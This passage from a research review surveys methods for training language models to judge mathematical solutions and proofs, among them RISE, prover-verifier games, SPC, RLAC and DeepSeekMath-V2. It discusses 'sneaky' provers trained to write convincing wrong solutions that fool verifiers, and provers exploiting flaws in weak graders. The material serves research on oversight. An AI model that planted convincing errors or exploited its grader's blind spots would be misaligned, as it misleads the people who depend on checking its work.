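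Chen and colleagues think that learning to judge teaches a model to notice its own errors while solving, so that it writes fewer useless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 cut short an untrained model's solutions to 1,545 problems and insert mistakes. Each model then had to continue from these flawed partial solutions. The model trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the one trained to solve reached it only slightly more often.

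This shows that the model recovers well from errors, but not that it identifies them. It could reach the right answer by ignoring the corrupted beginning and starting again, or by repairing the mistake without pointing it out. Sun and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to correct such errors as they write may be related to their failure to penalize them when grading others' work.

A simpler explanation for the improvement in solving is that judging a solution often involves solving the problem. *S²R* (2025), which taught models to verify and correct themselves, provides some evidence for this. To build its training data, it told frontier models to verify solutions without re-solving the problem, but most of them still tended to re-solve it. If Chen and colleagues' models did the same, then rewarding correct verdicts also rewarded correct solutions, which would explain why the models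 got better at solving even if they got no better at finding errors. It would also explain why practice at judging improved the largest model's judging so little, since a good solver can already judge by comparing answers. Counting how often the models re-solved the problem before and after training would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Earlier attempts to train both skills

Researchers have for years trained models to check solutions, using labels that show whether each answer is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a solver wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model learned to label them right or wrong while continuing to train on ordinary text prediction. This checker worked slightly better when it started as a copy of the solver than when it started from the original pretrained model. Usually, as *V-STaR* (2024) describes,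 the solver writes many solutions and the checker picks the one it ranks highest.

Later methods use reinforcement learning to train both solving and checking. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a solver and a separate checker, whose comments on each step supply part of the solver's reward. According to *FABSVer* (2026), it is more common to train a single model to do both, with an objective that combines rewards for correct answers and correct verdicts.

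*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results for a single model. Its method, RISE, adds 128 judging examples to every batch of 1,024 solving examples. The researchers used it to train three Qwen2.5 base models, which they compared with models trained only to solve. The judging scores below are for each model's verdicts on its own solutions, averaged over five benchmarks.

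| Model | Judging, solving-only training | Judging, RISE | Solving, solving-only training | Solving, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 74.5% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| 3 billion | 35.8% | 74.3% | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| 7 billion | 46.6% | 69.2% | 41.7% | 42.9% |

The gains in judging are less impressive than they look because most of these models' solutions were wrong. The smallest RISE model solved 24.4% of the problems, so a checker that rejected every solution could have scored up to 75.6%, slightly more than the 74.5% the trained model scored at judging. On the 2024 AIME, the same model solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, while rejecting all of them could have scored 97.1%.

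The training still helped. On MATH500, the smallest RISE model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, whereas giving the same verdict every time would have been right at most 54.6% of the time. The matching model trained only to solve problems gave correct verdicts on just 5.0% of its AIME solutions. Nearly all of its solutions were wrong, so it must have accepted most of them, unless it failed to give a usable verdict. RISE therefore seems to have stopped the model from accepting most of its wrong solutions, but the headline averages exaggerate how well the models learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

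Solving improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. When Liu and colleagues added judging examples until there were as many as solving examples, judging kept improving, but solving rose, dipped slightly and rose again.

Their results also raise the possibility that Chen and colleagues' solving-only baseline was weak on MATH500. Liu and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model at 73.8% on this benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same model scored 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on judging. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if the baseline was weak, matching it is less impressive.

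### Training on the model's own verdicts

All of these methods need reference answers. If a model's judgments were good enough, they could replace the references, and the model could improve on problems that nobody has solved. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is who from what the islanders say, and puzzles with more islanders are harder.

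The model writes several solutions to each puzzle and judges each one repeatedly. Training then makes it prefer solutions that it mostly accepted over those it mostly rejected. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same training with true labels in place of the model's verdicts.

Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. Training on its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, while training on true labels raised it to 46.6%. The gains carried over to the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, where accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% with its own verdicts and to 21.4% with true labels. A second stage of training on harder puzzles raised overall accuracy to 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with true labels, which widened the gap from 5.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

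Letting a model criticise and revise its own solutions helped the larger model most. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. After training on a broad set of reasoning problems, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and stayed at about 89% on school word problems. Qi and colleagues also found that training barely changed the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. They conclude that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

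After one round, the 4-billion-parameter model also judged solutions to the training puzzles more accurately, although the training had only changed which solutions it tended to write. Together with the result for Chen and colleagues' largest model, this suggests that learning to solve problems can improve judging, at least when a judge can succeed by comparing answers.

### What answer labels teach about flawed reasoning

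In Sun and colleagues' bike-trip problem, the flawed solution skips the second subtraction but still reaches the correct answer, 25 miles. Suppose this solution is used in Chen and colleagues' training, where the model sees the full text and gives eight verdicts. Six accept the solution, and two reject it because it never mentions the 15 miles. Since the answer is labeled "correct", the six accepting verdicts get +0.58 each and the two rejecting verdicts get −1.73 each. Training therefore makes the model less likely to object to the missing step.

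*Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers a way to put this formally. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which a reward passes bad solutions, and ρ⁻ the rate at which it fails good ones. If errors are otherwise random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If "good" instead means soundly reasoned, then among solutions with right answers, the answer labels pass all the flawed ones and all the sound ones, so ρ⁺ is 1, ρ⁻ is 0 and J is 0. The labels therefore contain no information about whether the reasoning in these solutions is sound, however many of them the model judges.

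Such solutions are probably common in training. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of a model's right-answer solutions failed at least one check of their reasoning. If the same rate applied to Chen and colleagues' batches, training would reward the model for accepting flawed reasoning in about 22 of the 64 solutions labelled "correct". *FAPO* (2025) reports that right answers with flawed reasoning persist throughout training on answer rewards, so the problem doesn't go away as the solver improves.

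This kind of training therefore may not cure answer confirmation bias and might strengthen it. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured, before and after training, how often a model accepts flawed solutions with right answers.

The training may also have some benefit. The other half of each batch consists of solutions with wrong answers, most of which contain a real error. A model that can't solve the problem has to look for that error, and may get better at reading arguments as a result. It might also learn to judge whether an answer is right separately from whether the reasoning is sound, so that practice at judging answers doesn't make it worse at judging reasoning.

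Shi and Jin come closest to testing this. They trained their checker only on answer labels, with a prompt to judge only whether the final answer was correct. Its accuracy on 2024 AIME solutions rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. In one example from the 2025 AIME, it accepted a right answer "despite some initial confusion in their explanation". This was correct under the prompt, but it is also the kind of leniency that VAIR exposes.

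Shi and Jin then gave the checker proofs of ten olympiad problems and told it to verify every step. Comparing final answers doesn't help with these problems, because the conclusion is given. Experts found two of the proofs correct and eight flawed. The checker accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the flawed ones. For one of the seven, about hockey players who keep changing their votes for captain, the checker wrote that the conclusion was right but that the fourth step misdescribed how the votes moved.

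So a model trained on answer labels can still object to bad reasoning behind a right conclusion. But the test can't show that the training helped, because Shi and Jin did not try the untrained model on the same proofs. The test also used only ten proofs. Catching seven of the eight flawed ones is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 47% to 99.7%, and a checker that rejected every proof would have scored eight out of ten.

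Graders trained on expert marks avoid the problem with answer labels, but experts have to supply those marks. Researchers could easily test whether training on answer labels strengthens the bias by running Chen and colleagues' models on VAIR and its comparison sets before and after training. If it does, the trained models should catch more of the wrong answers and fewer of the VAIR flaws.

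## Training a critic against a model that plants errors

A model that practises judging its own solutions sees only the mistakes it happens to make, and it makes fewer as it improves. A second model can supply harder practice if its training rewards it for writing wrong solutions that look right. When the first model learns to catch one kind of error, the second has to find another kind to keep earning the reward.

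### Prover-verifier games

This approach goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Anil, Zhang and colleagues had one model, the prover, try to convince another, the verifier, on toy yes-or-no problems. They showed that some versions of the game lead to better outcomes than others.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the game to school mathematics at OpenAI. Their prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much compute. The prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer.

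Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it meets two conditions. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x.

- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution z is right and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every wrong solution z that a prover of the same kind could write, v(x, z) = 0.

They prove that both conditions hold at equilibrium when the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium. Real networks meet the conditions only approximately, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

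In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier. Sneaky solutions that worked in one round become training data for the next verifier, so the same trick soon stops working.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets its margin as a reward if it suits the prover's role, which means being correct for a helpful prover or incorrect for a sneaky one. If it doesn't suit the role, the margin becomes a penalty. For example, if a correct solution scores 2 above the average and an incorrect one scores 1 above it, a helpful prover gets +2 and −1 for them, and a sneaky prover gets −2 and +1.

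This rule penalises correct solutions that fail to convince, which seems odd for a helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, with a flat penalty for any solution whose correctness did not suit the prover's role. The two provers then developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. Under the first rule, the classifier separated the provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Any checker trained against a single source of errors could likewise learn to recognise that source's style instead of its errors.

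OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the planted errors changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover reasoned correctly until the last line, where it wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the error.

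### Did checking get easier?

The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round, using three reward rules. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round.

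A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. If their suspicion is right, the method would work badly for two equally capable models that check each other.

They also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and together they gave about 16,000 verdicts on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.

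For comparison, the researchers trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's.

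This training improved the helpful prover's accuracy at solving problems only about half as much as training for right answers alone improved the other prover's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The contractors did better because the solutions were clearer, not because they had become better checkers, so this result, though useful, concerns how a model writes. The researchers also reported that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot study whose design flaws they acknowledged.

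Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might arise because the model used the same text to find the answer and to explain it. They suggested having a second model rewrite the solutions. Kim and Lee tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to solve school mathematics problems, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller verifier. In training, the translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or made a wrong answer unusually convincing.

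The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, so accuracy barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Translation also changes what the reader checks, because the translator can supply a sound derivation for a correct answer that the solver only guessed. That derivation helps a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it gives no evidence that the solver reasons well.

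### How the Self-Play Critic works

The verifier in these games gives a whole solution a single score. *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains a critic that examines one step at a time and explains its verdict. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who trained models to judge their own solutions.) The critic's opponent, called the sneaky generator, turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones.

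The game starts with a solution, written by one of three open models, that reaches the right answer. The generator picks one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites one step of the solution to include it. In the bike-trip problem, it might change "60 − 20 = 40 miles remained" to "60 − 20 = 30 miles remained".

An automatic test then checks whether the new step is wrong. Like many labels for process reward models, the test relies on repeated completions, here written by the model that wrote the solution. The altered step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. If even one completion corrects the false claim that 60 − 20 is 30 and reaches the right answer, the altered step fails the test.

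The strict rule keeps most harmless changes from being labeled as errors in the critic's training. Suppose the generator only rewords a step, and completions from it still succeed 75% of the time. The chance that four in a row fail, which would mark the step as an error, is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

If the altered step passes the test, the critic reads the problem, the solution up to that point and the new step, then writes a short critique and a verdict. The critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1 if the critic catches the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't. The generator also gets −1 for any step that fails the test. The critic has to judge unaltered steps too, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

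Both players are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were trained before the game. The generator was trained on 13,000 examples of correct steps turned into wrong ones, and the critic on about 21,800 critiques written by a DeepSeek model and shortened by a GPT-4 model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K, a large collection of solution steps that people have marked as correct or wrong. Only the game itself works without manual step labels, although they describe SPC as removing the need for them.

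### What the critic learned

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of steps labelled by people. Each set contains equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| SPC before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| SPC after one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
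| SPC after two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |

The finished critic beat every model it was compared with, including a process reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels. The game improved its scores by 4.8 to 6.9 points. Earlier training, which used human labels, had improved them by 6.7 to 18.2 points, more than the game did on each of the three tests.

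On PRM800K, the game made the critic better at both accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones. On DeltaBench, which has long solutions by reasoning models, the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The Matthews correlation coefficient still improved, from 0.10 to 0.21, so the critic got better overall at telling correct steps from wrong ones. But because it became more lenient, it is less useful to anyone who mainly wants to catch errors.

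The critic's score depended heavily on which opponent it was paired with to produce training data. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this lopsided match to produce more training data, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on that data along with the first round's gave the final score of 77.7%. The game therefore needs someone to keep the players well matched. Two rounds are too few to show whether the critic would keep improving.

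The critic also checked each step of other models' solutions as they wrote them, and the models rewrote rejected steps up to five times. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%, with no extra training for those models. But a majority vote over five solutions did about as well, with 55.6% and 82.0%. Combining the critic with the vote did better than either, at 62.8% and 85.2%.

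### Telling helpful criticism from misleading criticism

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model that receives the criticism. In their Critic-Discernment Game, a solver answers a mathematics problem. A helpful critic then points out a mistake without correcting it if the answer is wrong, or a misleading critic invents a mistake if the answer is right. The solver has to decide whether to change its solution without knowing which critic it is facing.

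The solver wins if its final answer is right, and it gets a bonus if its first answer was also right. The helpful critic wins if the solver corrects its answer, and the misleading critic wins if the solver gives up a right one. After each round, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the three models on examples of their own successful play. They include a misleading critique only if it fools the solver in more than 75% of repeated attempts.

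The evaluation measured solving and error detection separately. In the error-detection test, the model had to say whether each of 200 correct and 200 wrong steps was correct, on problems it could usually solve. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after two rounds.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solving GSM8K problems | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Solving MATH500 problems | 49.4% | 51.7% |
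| Judging steps on GSM8K | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Judging steps on MATH500 | 55.4% | 67.5% |

Judging improved much more than solving. On a test this small, the 4.9-point gain on GSM8K could be chance, but the 12.1-point gain on MATH500 is probably real. Some of that gain may have come from reducing a bias towards one verdict. On a balanced test, a judge with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives has an F1 score equal to its accuracy. The model's F1 on MATH500 exceeded its accuracy by nine points before training and by four points afterwards.

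Wang and colleagues also trained the model on its own correct solutions, without critics. This raised its F1 for judging steps on MATH500 from 64.4 to 67.4. The full game raised it to 71.4, so practice at solving problems accounts for some of the improvement and the game adds more. Removing either critic from the game lowered the score to about 69.

In another test, the model rechecked its own answers. After the game, it was less likely to change right answers to wrong ones, and on GSM8K it did so less than half as often as before. But it corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

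### Competing to solve the problem

Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, describes a contest that supposedly makes two models grade each other's reasoning. One model drafts solutions to a problem. The other reads a summary of one draft, with the final answer left out, and then solves the same problem. A right answer earns the second model 2 points, or 3 if the draft was wrong. The models swap roles at every training step.

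With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the trained pair solved 61% of a set of hard mathematics problems. A single model trained on answers alone solved 30%, or 35% when it could revise its first attempt. A pair trained without the extra point for beating a wrong draft solved 46%. Each figure comes from one training run. For each pair, Beliaev tested the two models in both orders and reported the higher test score.

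These are large gains in producing solutions, but Beliaev did not test whether either model could judge one. The rewards don't grade reasoning either. The drafter's reward depends on its own answer and formatting, so it doesn't fall when the second model exploits a flaw in the draft. The second model never has to say whether the draft is right, and can earn full reward by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch.

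### What the labels leave out

In all of these games, an error counts only if it leads to a wrong final answer. Suppose SPC's generator replaces the second subtraction in the bike-trip solution with the unsupported claim that Henry rode 25 miles between the stops. Completions from this step still reach the right answer, so the step fails SPC's test and never reaches the critic, and the generator loses a point.

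The generator therefore learns to avoid this sort of flaw, as well as circular arguments and unsupported premises that still let the solver reach the right answer. Models often miss these flaws in the VAIR dataset, so the game gives the critic no practice where it most needs it.

Like training on answer labels, the game may even teach the critic to accept such flaws. The game takes its examples of correct steps from solutions with right answers, without checking the reasoning, so a solver's unexplained jump to 25 miles could count as correct. A critic that objected to it would get −1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

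Two features of SPC might offset the problem. Before the game, the critic trains on human labels of the steps themselves, so it may already have learned to object to some flaws that don't change the answer. It also judges most steps before the final answer appears, so it can't approve them just because the answer is right. That should help with an unsupported premise in the middle of a solution, but not with the bike trip, where the flawed step gives the answer.

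The Critic-Discernment Game has a similar problem. If the solver reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, the game assigns it a misleading critic. Suppose the critic correctly objects that the bike-trip solution never uses the 15 miles. The solver wins as long as it keeps its answer of 25, whether it adds the missing subtraction or dismisses the objection, so it has no incentive to acknowledge that the critic is right.

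Wang and colleagues' test of error detection can't reveal this problem, because all of its wrong steps come from solutions with wrong answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested with human labels but did not report separate results for errors that leave the final answer unchanged. So neither study shows whether training against planted errors makes a critic better at spotting bad arguments for right answers.

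### Rewarding critics for specific objections

Another option is to reward a critic for identifying a specific failure that an external checker can confirm. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for short biographies and computer programs. For a biography, the critic flags a claim as false, and an automatic checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. The critic wins if the checker confirms the failure. Otherwise, the model that wrote the biography or program wins.

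Under this rule, a critic gets no reward for rejecting a bad output for the wrong reason. The rule also reduces the number of checks, because only suspicious claims need looking up. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed nearly six times as many checks.

It is harder to tell how much the critic learned. In the programming experiment, Wu and colleagues compared it with a frozen critic, which got no further training. The share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training seems to have helped the critic keep up with the other model, but its success rate did not rise. By then the two critics also faced different opponents. The trained critic's opponent wrote slightly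 better programs, so its errors may have been harder to find.

The biographies provide better evidence that the critic learned. Late in training, about 19% of the claims the frozen critic flagged were false, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. The models trained against the two critics made errors at similar rates on test biographies, where about 18% of their claims were false. The frozen critic therefore did little better than picking claims at random, while the trained critic found false claims about twice as often as random picking would. This comparison is rough because the critics' figures come from training and the error rates come from testing.

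The critic must always propose a failure, so these experiments don't show whether it could recognise sound work. The method also depends on a reliable checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's results with random ones, the biographies ended up slightly less accurate than before training. A checker can run a program or look up a date of birth, but to confirm that a mathematical argument skips a necessary step, it must be able to follow the argument.

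## Training proof graders on expert marks

Several teams have had mathematicians mark proofs written by language models, then trained other models to reproduce the marks. These marks label the quality of the reasoning, which is missing from training data that labels only whether the final answer is correct.

### Why proofs are a different test

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion. One olympiad problem asks for a proof that among any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Every attempt ends with that claim, whether or not the argument is valid. A grader therefore has to judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones, because it can't tell good attempts from bad ones by solving the problem and comparing answers.

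Answer confirmation bias can still mislead proof graders. A grader can usually assume that the conclusion is true, so a flawed proof resembles a VAIR item, in which bad reasoning leads to a correct answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a single model to write and grade proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The bike-trip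 solution, which leaves out one subtraction, would probably get 0.5.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique listing any flaws, and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader earns

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on the content of the critique. If a proof omits one case and the expert gave it 0.5, a grader that misses the omission but objects to a correct line of algebra can also give it 0.5 and receive the full reward.

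### Grading the critique

To fix this, experts also scored a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the flaws were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks, and added its mark to the grader's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The table applies both rules to the proof with the omitted case. The marks for the critiques are illustrative.

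| Grader's response | R_score | R_meta | Reward without R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the omission, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to correct algebra, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the omission but calls it fatal, gives 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the terms multiply, an accurate score can't make up for an invented flaw.

The method assumes that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, judge whole solutions to research-level problems and, separately, specific errors that a model had proposed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ability to separate good cases from bad ones was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. However, the two tests use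 different items, and some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss.

With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of DeepSeek's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, removing nearly three quarters of the shortfall from a perfect mark, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality marks and the reward, so a grader that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also show an increase. Experts could mark the new critiques to show how much of the improvement is real.

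Accuracy did not change, so this stage did not make the grader better at deciding which proofs are sound. At best, the grader learned to give better reasons for the same verdicts, which would still help anyone who has to act on a critique, including a model revising its proof.

Conversely, verdicts can improve when nobody checks the reasons. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded graders only for correct verdicts. Some critiques repeated phrases, interrupted themselves or jumped to a verdict, but still earned a reward when the verdict was right. Training then made such critiques more common, and the model often broke down within five to ten steps. To prevent this, they had another model cancel the reward for garbled critiques, without checking the mathematics. Their largest grader's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people. Accepting every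 proof would have scored 59%.

### Using the grader to train a prover

Shao and colleagues next used the grader's scores to reward a prover. When they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

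R_Y is the grader's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the prover's self-assessment, calculated as R_score × R_meta, with the grader's score in place of the expert's.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first, second and fourth rows assume a perfect critique. A prover that can't solve the problem earns some reward by admitting it, but much more by finding and repairing the flaw.

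The prover also gains from any flaw the grader misses, so a weak grader could teach it to write proofs that only look rigorous. This is a risk for the small prover described in *QED-Nano* (2026), which was trained in a similar way with GPT-oss-20B as the grader, chosen for its speed. On VAIR, GPT-oss-20B accepted most of the solutions with a skipped step, though the grading rubric in *QED-Nano* may make it stricter.

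### New labels without experts

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find and experts need longer to mark its proofs. DeepSeek therefore has the grader critique each new proof many times. If a critique reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the critique several times, and the flaw counts as confirmed if most checks agree. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. DeepSeek sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them.

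Repetition helps because it turns rare successes into training data. If the grader finds a subtle flaw in one reading out of 20, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of finding the flaw at least once in 64 readings. Training on the resulting label then makes the grader more likely to find such a flaw in a single reading.

But if the grader never notices a certain kind of flaw, more readings won't help. A proof with that flaw gets a 1, and training rewards the grader for accepting it. This matters because the automatic labels entirely replaced expert marks in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with the experts, but they give no figures.

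Yang and colleagues kept people involved with much less human work. They used three models to judge each proof a total of five times, and kept only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. They divided these proofs into 30 batches by the source of the problem and how a model had written the proof. People then checked up to about 2.5% of each batch, and the researchers discarded any batch where people disagreed with the labels too often. In the 18 batches that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked. This took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to label all 20,904 training examples by hand. The audits can expose a batch in which all three models often miss flaws, though they can't correct such a miss in a single proof.

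### What DeepSeek's results measure

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results are for writing proofs, which experts marked. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

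For each competition problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The results therefore also reflect how well the model grades, since a poor grader would often have selected bad proofs. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total, and experts marked only the highest-scoring proofs, so the results don't provide a false acceptance rate.

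DeepSeek used its own grader instead of experts to mark two other sets of proofs. On 91 problems written in-house, the grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gave the model's proofs of 31 olympiad shortlist problems higher scores after revision. Both results favour DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek had trained to score well with this grader.

### A benchmark for grading

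*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models grade proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. For each flawed proof, they identified the first fatal error and any smaller errors before it. Models then had to judge the proofs and explain their verdicts.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' notes. Many of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the sound proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones.

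Kong and colleagues compared 11 models' skill at proving with their skill at grading on 31 of the doctoral problems. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Skill at proving correlated strongly with rejecting flawed proofs (0.78), but negatively with accepting sound ones (−0.49). The correlation between skill at proving and a score combining the two grading measures was only 0.21.

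Better provers thus tended to be stricter graders, sometimes without good reason. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, and the researchers attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error. A model may need to train on experts' marks to learn which omissions experts allow.

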